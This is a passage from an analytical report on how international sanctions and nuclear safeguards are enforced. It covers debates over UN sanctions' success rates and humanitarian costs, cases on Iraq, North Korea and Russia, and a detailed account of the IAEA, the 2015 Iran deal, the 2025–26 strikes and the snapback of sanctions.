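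The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2008, saying that it was judging the EU's regulation and not the UN resolution behind it. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi because the EU had given him no chance to answer the accusations, but left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct the fault. The EU sent him a short summary of the committee's reasons and froze his assets again. Kadi won a second case in 2010, and the European Court of Justice upheld the result in July 2013, nine months after the UN committee took him off its list.

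The Charter required European governments to keep the money frozen, but EU law barred them from doing so without a fair procedure. The Council eased the conflict by appointing an ombudsperson in December 2009 to review requests for removal from the list. Since June 2011, a name that the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off after 60 days, unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them takes the matter to the full Council. The reform covers only the list for al-Qaeda and, later, Islamic State. In Medellín's case the US Supreme Court had refused to carry out an international ruling. The European court went further and stopped its governments from carrying out a Council decision. The Council changed its procedure partly because it needed European law to freeze anything in Europe.

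### Forty successes or five?

The Council imposed mandatory sanctions only twice in its first four decades, on Rhodesia in 1966 and South Africa in 1977. By August 1994 it had imposed them on eight more targets, according to *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997). This enthusiasm for sanctions came partly from a 1985 study by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, expanded in 1990. The study covered 115 uses of sanctions since 1914 and counted 40 (about 34%) as successes.

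They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target met the demand and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two and called any result of 9 or more a success. A case could therefore qualify with a 3 on both scales, even if a war or a coup was going on at the same time. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) extended the work to 174 case studies, and the success rate stayed at about a third.

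Pape reexamined the 40 successes and accepted five, about 4% of the original 115 cases. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands, the threat or use of sanctions came before the concession, and nothing else explained it better. By his count, force had settled 18. Nigeria's blockade of breakaway Biafra, for example, ended in 1970 because the federal army won the war. In eight others, he found no evidence that the target had made the concession at all. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, which excluded trade disputes and attempts to weaken an enemy's military economy, and three were unclear.

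Elliott replied that Pape set too strict a standard by requiring sanctions to work alone, when governments nearly always combine them with other pressure. Pape defended his count in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. His standard is right for a government that wants to know whether sanctions can replace force, but it is little help in judging whether sanctions are worth adding to other measures. His recount also could only lower the success rate, because he re-examined the successes and not the 75 failures. The higher figure has its own weakness, because scoring the sanctions' contribution means judging what the target would have done without them. *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* (Drury 1998) also found statistical problems in the original study serious enough to affect its advice to governments.

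Pape's explanation for the failures has held up better than his exact count. He argued that nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners, that capable governments find substitutes for the goods they lose, and that unpopular rulers can shift the burden onto their opponents.

### Threats that work go uncounted

Lists of imposed sanctions usually leave out governments that gave in to the threat alone. Thompson warned that, in enforcement generally, the visible cases are mostly those in which the threat had already failed. Suppose a hundred governments face a threat of sanctions. Forty give in at once, sixty refuse, and twelve of those sixty give in after the sanctions begin. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will record a success rate of 20%, although 52 of the hundred governments complied.

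Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005*, tried to fill this gap by searching newspapers and news archives for threats as well as sanctions. They found 1,412 cases. In 567 of them (40%), a government threatened sanctions but never imposed them. Not all of these threats worked, since some of the governments that made them backed down or stopped mentioning them.

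Nearly half the cases in the broader dataset are disputes purely about trade, in which a threatened tariff may be enough to end a subsidy, and we can learn little from them about whether a government would give up a weapon. The dataset also records full surrender, partial surrender and negotiated settlement separately, so a researcher who counts settlements as successes will get a higher success rate than one who doesn't.

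Even this count leaves out much of what threats may achieve. The United States threatens by law to sanction any country that sponsors terrorism or, in many cases, explodes a nuclear device. Morgan and colleagues excluded such standing threats unless a state broke the conditions, because otherwise every law-abiding country would have counted as a success. The rule was sensible, but it means the data would omit a government that quietly dropped a weapons plan for fear of sanctions.

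Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, conclude that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them, because sanctions begin only after the target has misjudged the other side's resolve. They cite reports that the threat of international sanctions helped persuade President Saleh of Yemen to step down in 2012 and President Kiir of South Sudan to sign a peace agreement in 2015. A Council threat is believable only if the target thinks no permanent member will protect it.

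### Coercing, constraining and signalling

The studies so far measure whether the target gave in, but the Council often has a more modest aim. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), a research project on UN sanctions, distinguishes three purposes. Some sanctions are meant to coerce the target into meeting a specific demand, such as joining peace talks. Others are meant to constrain the target by making it harder to do what the Council has forbidden, for instance by keeping weapons from a rebel army. Sanctions can also be meant to signal support for a norm and stigmatise whoever broke it.

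The consortium studied 23 sets of UN sanctions from 1991 to 2013 and split them into 63 episodes. A new episode generally began when a Council resolution changed the type, target or purpose of the sanctions. One episode could have several purposes, and the researchers judged each separately. Coercion succeeded 10% of the time, while constraining and signalling each succeeded about 27%.

| Study | Sample | Test of success | Success rate |
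|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott (1990) | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | The target largely met the demand and sanctions helped | 34% |
| Pape | The same 115 cases | The target conceded and nothing else explains it better | 4% |
| Targeted Sanctions Consortium, coercing | UN targeted sanctions, 1991–2013 | The target changed its behaviour | 10% |
| Targeted Sanctions Consortium, constraining or signalling | UN targeted sanctions, 1991–2013 | Sanctions limited or stigmatised the target | 27% |

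The consortium's rates rest on only 63 episodes, so judging three of them differently could have moved a rate by about five percentage points. The researchers also left out comprehensive embargoes, such as the one imposed on Iraq in 1990. The Council tends to get hard cases. Many of its targets have been armed groups or governments in civil wars, and Kruiper and Charron (2026), in *Too Targeted?*, count 19 mandatory UN regimes for conflicts within states since 1990. Leaders who expect to die if they lose a war are unlikely to give in to protect their money.

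Success at signalling is also the hardest of the three to verify. Biersteker and van Bergeijk admit that most targets feel no shame, because they don't share the norm they have broken. They report that neighbours shunned some men the UN had listed for financing terrorism, although the men thought their cause was just. Such stigma may discourage imitators, but it doesn't make the target comply with the rule.

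In their chapter, sanctions succeed in almost half of cases when trade between the two sides exceeds 10% of the target's economy, compared with a third overall. About 40% of successes come in the first year, while some 60% of failures last more than three years. This is partly because sanctions end when they work, but targets also adapt by finding new suppliers and customers. Sanctions succeed more often when their demands are narrow. Libya handed over the two Lockerbie suspects for trial in April 1999, and the Council suspended its sanctions at once. Few governments could so clearly satisfy a broad demand such as "improve human rights".

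### Who pays?

Sanctions that fail can still do great damage. The economists Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier estimated in 2015 that UN sanctions cut annual growth in a country's output per person by more than two percentage points. The effects lasted ten years and added up to a loss of about a quarter of that output. Sanctions imposed by the United States alone had a smaller effect. These estimates are averages over many kinds of sanctions, and countries under UN sanctions are often at war or badly governed, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss the sanctions caused.

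Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) tried to separate those causes in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (The Lancet Global Health), which covers 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They compared death rates in years with and without sanctions, adjusting for income, war, democracy and other differences, and gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones. Deaths among children under five were about 9% higher under sanctions. Infant mortality did not rise before sanctions began, and the effect grew the longer sanctions lasted, which makes it less likely that rising mortality had prompted the sanctions.

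As a further check, the study used voting in the UN General Assembly. Western governments more readily sanction countries that vote differently from them, and those votes should have no direct effect on child survival. The method would be misleading if governments that oppose the West also tend to run their economies or hospitals badly. The study acknowledges this risk, though most of its results held after controlling for economic policy.

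From these estimates they calculated that unilateral sanctions by the United States or the EU caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (uncertainty range 368,000 to 761,000), more than five times the number of battle deaths. The main calculation applies the same average effect to every country under sanctions, whether it faced a severe embargo or a narrow restriction. The total should therefore carry less weight than the finding that mortality rises. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, funded the research, and Rodríguez has served as an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela.

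Rodríguez and colleagues found no detectable effect of UN sanctions on deaths. This may be because the Council has tried since the 1990s to spare civilians, but the researchers warn that their data cannot rule out substantial harm. An earlier study by Jerg Gutmann and colleagues linked UN sanctions to a loss of 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy.

Iran doesn't fit the pattern easily. Majdzadeh points out that life expectancy there showed no clear break when sanctions changed, despite decades of severe pressure (*Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, 2026). He argues that families and the health system absorbed much of the damage through higher medical bills and interrupted treatment, and that researchers should track medicine shortages instead of waiting for deaths. He had also co-signed *Beyond national resilience* (Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues, 2025), a letter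 that called the mortality study's evidence compelling.

Economists disagree more sharply about Venezuela. Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles argued in 2026 that most of the country's economic collapse came before the sanctions. Rodríguez rejects this in *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse* and accuses them of ignoring the price of oil. The dispute shows how hard it is to assign blame in a single country, even when everybody agrees that its economy collapsed.

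Aid cuts can also be deadly, though the mortality study did not count them as sanctions. Researchers at Stanford Global Health (2025) found that aid sanctions lasting five years or more can cancel out 64% of a poor country's progress in reducing maternal deaths and 26% of its progress in reducing deaths of children under five.

### Iraq: force, then thirteen years of embargo

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq, with exceptions for medicine and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. In November it authorised states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Cuba and Yemen voted against the resolution and China abstained. An American-led coalition started bombing in mid-January and drove Iraq out of Kuwait by the end of February. Hufbauer and Schott had told Congress in December that sanctions would probably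 force a withdrawal within one to two years, but the war began before that prediction could be tested.

In April 1991 the Council kept the embargo in place for a new purpose, to make Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and accept inspectors to verify this. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years, and they left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. Partly because of this obstruction, many governments believed in 2003 that Iraq still had such weapons.

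After the United States and its allies invaded that March, their search team found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed most of its chemical weapons in 1991, and that Saddam Hussein's priority had been to escape the sanctions, after which he hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes. The sanctions had deprived those programmes of money and imports, although inspections and bombing also helped to limit them. In the consortium's terms, the sanctions were far more effective at constraining Iraq than at coercing it.

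Iraqi civilians suffered as incomes collapsed and much of the population came to depend on government rations. In 1996, after long resistance, Iraq accepted a UN programme that let it sell oil to buy food and medicine. It sold about $64 billion worth of oil, and a UN inquiry later found that the regime had taken about $1.8 billion in kickbacks and surcharges.

The embargo caused severe hardship, but the number of deaths is much less certain. A survey that UNICEF helped run in 1999 suggested that child mortality had more than doubled in the areas under Saddam's control, and campaigners widely repeated an estimate of half a million dead children. That estimate is not reliable. Later surveys found no such rise in child mortality, and Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that the Iraqi government had rigged the 1999 results.

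The embargo also gave Iraq little reason to cooperate, because sanctions could continue even if it complied. The embargo had no end date, so lifting it required a new Council decision, which the United States could veto. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said she did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. The veto can therefore preserve sanctions as well as block them. The snapback rule that restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 was designed to use the veto this way, by requiring a Council vote to keep sanctions lifted, which any permanent member could block.

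### North Korea: rules without a UN monitor

North Korea has tested five more nuclear weapons since the Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006. The Council tightened the sanctions in response to the tests and to missile launches. By the end of 2017 it had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year and ordered other states to send North Korean workers home. China and Russia voted for all of these measures.

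The sanctions hurt North Korea's economy. South Korea's central bank estimated that it shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018, when official exports fell by more than 80%. North Korea paused its long-range missile tests and held two summits with President Trump, but the talks collapsed in 2019 and it kept its weapons. Sanctions may have helped persuade it to negotiate, though it had also just finished an intense series of tests and had less need to continue for a while.

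The sanctions on North Korea outlasted the Council's agreement about them. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have tightened the sanctions after new missile launches. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had monitored the sanctions since 2009. Thirteen members supported renewal and China abstained. The panel had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, a trade that Russia had voted in the Council to ban. The panel stopped work at the end of April.

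The sanctions remain in force because they have no end date and any permanent member can veto their removal. But the panel's mandate expired unless the Council renewed it, so Russia could end the panel by vetoing the renewal, even though it could not repeal the sanctions on its own.

In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Its second, in October 2025, estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since January 2024. The team can publish its members' intelligence without Russia's approval. But its members are the United States and ten American allies, so Russia and China can dismiss its findings more easily than those of a panel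 that included their own nationals. The team also can't propose names for the UN sanctions list.

### Russia: coalitions without the Council

On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that deplored the full-scale invasion of Ukraine it had launched the day before. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Two days later the Council referred the war to an emergency session of the General Assembly, a procedural decision that Russia could not veto.

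On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to five, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. It later suspended Russia from the UN's Human Rights Council and recommended a register of the damage in Ukraine. Under a 1950 resolution called Uniting for Peace, it could also have recommended sanctions, though it could not have ordered them. Support for Ukraine in the Assembly later weakened. In February 2025 a resolution that again called for Russia's withdrawal got only 93 votes, and the United States voted against it.

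States that wanted to punish Russia had to act on their own authority. The United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and others froze Russia's reserves, cut its major banks off from international payments and restricted exports of advanced technology. In December 2022 a coalition of mostly Western governments barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian oil sold above $60 a barrel. Sanctions outside the Council are common. The Global Sanctions Database, an academic project, lists about 600 sanctions programmes of all kinds in 2023, and the UN ran a small fraction of them.

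Russia's economy shrank slightly in 2022 and then grew by about 4% a year in 2023 and 2024, helped by military spending and new customers for its oil. India, which had bought very little Russian oil before the war, was getting more than a third of its imported oil from Russia by 2023. The sanctions raised the cost of the war, because Russia had to sell oil at a discount and buy electronic parts through intermediaries at higher prices, but Russia was still fighting in late 2025. An essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound had argued after the earlier sanctions over Crimea that economic pain "does not reliably deliver political acquiescence".

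The Council had not required states to stop trading with Russia, so India and China broke no UN duty by doing so. In December 2023 the United States put its own pressure on both countries by threatening to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Many banks in China and Turkey then delayed or refused Russian payments. The threat worked because most international banks need dollars, and few other governments could have applied such pressure. Peez, who studies economic sanctions, expects the Council to be "increasingly hamstrung", which would leave more of the enforcement to states with that kind of power.

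A coalition of this sort has to keep its members in agreement. The EU renews its economic sanctions on Russia every six months by unanimous vote, so any of its 27 governments can threaten to end them, and Hungary has repeatedly used that threat to win concessions. In December 2025 the EU moved its freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves to a legal basis that did not need regular unanimous renewal.

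## What did inspection, sanctions and force achieve in Iran?

Other states have tried almost every available tool on Iran's nuclear programme: inspections, UN sanctions, a negotiated deal, the automatic return of sanctions, and bombing. The 2015 deal cut Iran's stock of enriched uranium by about 98% and let inspectors monitor the rest. The bombing in June 2025 wrecked Iran's main enrichment plants, but inspectors then lost track of uranium that, if enriched further, would be enough for ten weapons. People who want a global regulator for AI often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects Iran.

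### How safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since May 1974, requires Iran to declare its nuclear facilities and material, keep accounts of both, and let inspectors check them. The inspectors weigh containers, take samples, and use seals and cameras to learn whether anyone has moved material between visits. They have no power to stop a diversion, so they try to detect one early enough for other governments to react.

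The main concern in Iran is enrichment. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors, and to about 90% for weapons. Ignoring losses, they would reduce 141 kg of natural uranium to 20 kg at 5%, 1.7 kg at 60% or 1.1 kg at 90%, each containing 1 kg of uranium-235. By 60%, they have already removed nearly all the unwanted material, so reaching 90% takes little further work. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains that much.

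An ordinary safeguards agreement works best on material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement. A state that signs it must declare more, including its uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. It must also let inspectors visit undeclared locations, usually on 24 hours' notice, and test for traces of nuclear material.

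Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 but has never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again from January 2016 to February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's Board, the agency cannot credibly rule out undeclared nuclear activity in Iran unless Iran applies the protocol.

### From the Board to the Security Council

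The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, judges the inspectors' findings. It decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and no state has a veto. It can find that a state has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, or that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. The second finding does not require proof that any material has gone to weapons.

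Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Board must call on a non-compliant state to correct the breach and must report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The article sets no deadline for the report, so the Board can use the delay to bargain. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut technical assistance, ask for the return of equipment and material, or suspend a state's membership rights. A majority of the Board can establish a breach, but heavier penalties depend on the Security Council.

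### Natanz and the first referral

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Hiding the construction at Natanz had not clearly broken Iran's safeguards agreement, because the rule Iran then followed required it to give the IAEA a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.

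In 2003 the inspectors established that Iran had breached its obligations by secretly importing uranium in 1991 and using some of it to test centrifuges. The exiles had told them where to look, but the inspectors took samples and asked questions, and so turned an accusation by Iran's opponents into evidence that other governments could use.

Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment while they negotiated, and the Board held off reporting Iran to the Council. The talks broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. The Board found Iran in non-compliance that September and reported it to the Council on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to three, with Russia and China in favour. Iran retaliated by ending its voluntary use of the Additional Protocol, which reduced the inspectors' access.

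The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in July 2006 and, when it refused, imposed the first sanctions that December. These banned trade in nuclear and missile technology and froze the assets of people and companies in the programme. The Council kept adding sanctions until June 2010, with Russian and Chinese support each time.

Iran kept expanding its enrichment program, from small test units in early 2006 to about 19,000 centrifuges by late 2013, and it was enriching some uranium to 20%. Sabotage also failed to stop it. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them.

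Stronger economic pressure came from outside the Council. In 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened to penalize foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports roughly halved. In 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief from sanctions, and his government reached an interim deal that November. Sanctions probably helped produce the deal, but the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran give up enrichment entirely. It is hard to say whether the sanctions or the concession would have been enough alone.

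### What the 2015 deal bought

Iran, the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the EU agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015. Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas (about 203 kg of uranium). It also agreed to run only about 5,000 centrifuges for ten years, remove the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, and apply the Additional Protocol. In return, the other parties would lift their nuclear-related sanctions, and the Council would end its own.

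The Obama administration estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from two or three months to at least a year. Building a usable weapon would have taken longer. The cap on the stock mattered because 203 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67% contains only 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's 25 kg threshold. Iran would also have had to enrich a lot of fresh uranium, using few centrifuges while inspectors watched.

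Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia in December 2015, and the deal took full effect the next month. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Even so, President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018, objecting that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. He then restored American sanctions, including those on foreign companies that traded with Iran.

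The deal had a strong penalty for an Iranian breach but none for an American one. Iran's main remedy was to stop complying. It waited a year, then exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level in July 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and that April it began enriching to 60%. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, estimated that Iran could produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb in one or two weeks.

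| Date | Stage | Highest enrichment level | Enriched uranium held |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Exiles reveal Natanz | None at Natanz, still under construction | Almost none |
| February 2006 | First referral to the Council | Under 5%, in small tests | Almost none |
| June 2010 | Last new round of UN sanctions | 20% | About 1,600 kg |
| November 2013 | Interim deal | 20% | About 5,000 kg, counting only gas |
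| January 2016 to May 2018 | 2015 deal in force, with the US taking part | 3.67% | Under 203 kg |
| February 2021 | Additional Protocol suspended | 20% | About 3,000 kg |
| 13 June 2025 | First Israeli strikes | 60% | 9,875 kg, including 441 kg at up to 60% |
| After June 2025 | Inspectors shut out of the enrichment plants | Unknown | Unknown |

### A finding one day, bombs the next

Since 2019 the IAEA had been asking Iran to explain traces of uranium at places it had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate amounted to non-compliance. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted to weapons, but it put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council.

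That same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the visit never took place. The United States joined on 22 June, striking Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

Israel said it was acting in self-defence against an imminent threat. But the Board had not found that Iran was building a bomb, and American intelligence agencies had judged in March that it was not. The Security Council had not authorised force. The strikes count as enforcement in that they removed part of what Iran had gained by breaking its limits, but international law does not allow force as a countermeasure. The IAEA's members had resolved decades earlier that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility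 violates the UN Charter.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), an Arabic-language newspaper, reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had seen no sign by October 2026 that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. That suggests the known plants have been out of action for at least sixteen months, though Iran may have equipment elsewhere. The IAEA has not been able to check Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

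Enriched uranium is easier to protect from attack than a centrifuge hall. Reuters reports in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (carried by The Straits Times) that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg of Iran's 60% enriched uranium remains at one site. By the agency's yardstick, that would be enough for at least four weapons if enriched further. Satellite images have shown vehicles near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored such material, but they can't show how much is inside.

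The strikes also disrupted inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. It was right about the law, but it could not enter the sites without Iran's consent.

### How snapback reversed the veto

Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted in July 2015 to endorse the deal, ended the earlier UN sanctions but included a way to restore them. Any state still taking part in the deal could notify the Council that another party was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

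Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto the resolution needed to stop the sanctions from returning, so Russia and China could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay it for up to six months if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

The threat of snapback had some effect. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but the European governments thought it too little. Ten days later, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, so it failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran never let inspectors into the bombed sites under the Cairo agreement, and formally ended it on 20 November, after the IAEA's Board demanded more information. Snapback was therefore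 more useful as a threat than after the Europeans carried it out.

Russia and China say that the sanctions never legally returned. They argue that the three European countries could not use the procedure because they had not first completed the deal's process for settling disputes. They also argue that the three had lost the right to enforce the deal by breaking it themselves, when they kept sanctions that they had promised to lift in October 2023. On that reasoning, The National (2026) reports, resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, and the sanctions ended with it.

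The three European states reply that they had opened the dispute process in January 2020, and that they kept their sanctions in 2023 because Iran was already far outside the limits. The text of the resolution supports them, because it lets a participant act on what it "believes" to be serious non-performance and only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's dispute process first. Iran's stock of enriched uranium was also about 49 times the cap.

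Russia and China have a precedent of sorts. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, mainly because the US had left the deal two years earlier. A state can therefore lose the right to use the procedure through its own conduct. But Britain, France and Germany had never withdrawn, so their claim was much stronger. The European reading seems better, though Russia and China can still refuse to carry out sanctions they regard as void.

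### War and a second referral

The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, and later ones damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and a heavy-water plant. The IAEA had to stop its remaining inspections.

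In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, but the two sides' accounts of it quickly diverged. Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said they could come only after a final agreement. The inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, in early June and again in September, but they did not get into any of the bombed enrichment plants.

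The Board had meanwhile put off its report to the Council several times. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, argued that more than a year of patience had produced no better cooperation and that the Statute left the Board no choice. On 9 September the Board referred Iran by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. This time Russia and China voted against, along with Niger.

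Iran rejected the referral. In bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry spokesman denies any non-compliance and blames the attacks for the inspectors' lack of access. The attacks help explain what happened after 13 June 2025, but not the Board's original finding, which concerned failures since 2019 and came a day before the bombing began. Iran's complaint about the referral's sponsors is stronger, because the United States was demanding that inspectors enter sites it had bombed twice, and the war was not over.

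The 2006 referral to the Security Council led to binding orders and sanctions within a year. The 2026 referral imposed nothing new, and two permanent members were likely to veto any further sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the 2026 resolution "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The Board had the same power under its Statute both times, but by 2026 the permanent members no longer agreed about Iran.

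### A committee with no chair

The return of the old resolutions also revived a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to report on violations, but neither could work without further decisions. Council members could not agree on a chair for the committee, so it did nothing. In April 2026 Russia and China rejected all eight experts whom UN officials had proposed for the panel.

The panel's mandate was also temporary. On 17 September the United States proposed a resolution to extend it for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. The American delegate said the experts "would have shined the light" on banned defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. Russia's ambassador replied that the draft had no legal basis because the sanctions had none.

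A veto could end the monitoring of the sanctions but not the sanctions themselves, as happened with North Korea in 2024. According to NDTV (2026), Western governments could then set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as they did for North Korea.

### Delay by agreement and delay by force

The limits in the 2015 deal held from January 2016 until Iran broke them in July 2019. During that period, inspectors knew how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and where it was. Critics fairly object that the deal was not a permanent solution, because many of the limits would have expired by 2031 and Iran kept its centrifuges and expertise. But Iran's enriched uranium stock grew to nearly ten tonnes only after the United States had left, so the record does not show what Iran would have done if all parties had stayed in the deal.

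The strikes ruined plants that Iran has apparently not tried to rebuild. Bombing did not need Iran's consent, and it destroyed equipment that years of UN sanctions had failed to stop Iran from installing. But nobody can now reliably estimate how long Iran would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb, because that depends on how much uranium enriched to 60% it still has and how many centrifuges it could connect. The attacks may also have made a bomb look more valuable to Iran's leaders, though there is no public evidence that they have decided to build one.

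The enrichment plant at Isfahan is the clearest example of what the inspectors lost. The IAEA has never been inside it and does not know its exact location. The agency said in its report of 13 November 2026 that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In September, the four Western powers had already noted in a joint statement that the agency saw no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out of the damaged sites (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

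Iran now treats access as something to trade. In November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's other conditions. Grossi proposed gradual technical steps instead. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (Republic World, 2026) reports that ten days later the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, added that the IAEA must condemn the strikes before asking to inspect their targets. American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire that month, so Iran had reason to fear that any site it reopened could become a target again.

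## Which treaties have changed behaviour without a central enforcer?

Iran's case went to the Security Council, but most treaties have to work without the Council. The broadest study of treaties' effects found that only those on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended, and that other treaties worked better if they carried penalties. The Montreal Protocol and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body that sets standards against money laundering, both changed governments' behaviour by controlling access to trade or finance. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable leverage, and the ban on chemical weapons could not make Syria reveal its whole arsenal.

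### What 224 studies of treaties found

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that used statistics to estimate a treaty's effects. Co-author Mathieu Poirier told the science magazine Nautilus that only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine. The combined analysis covered 53 treaties.

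The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and torture, so the researchers converted every result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). If a study finds that a treaty raised trade by 6%, with a standard error of two percentage points, the z-statistic is 3. Chance alone seldom produces a value above 2.

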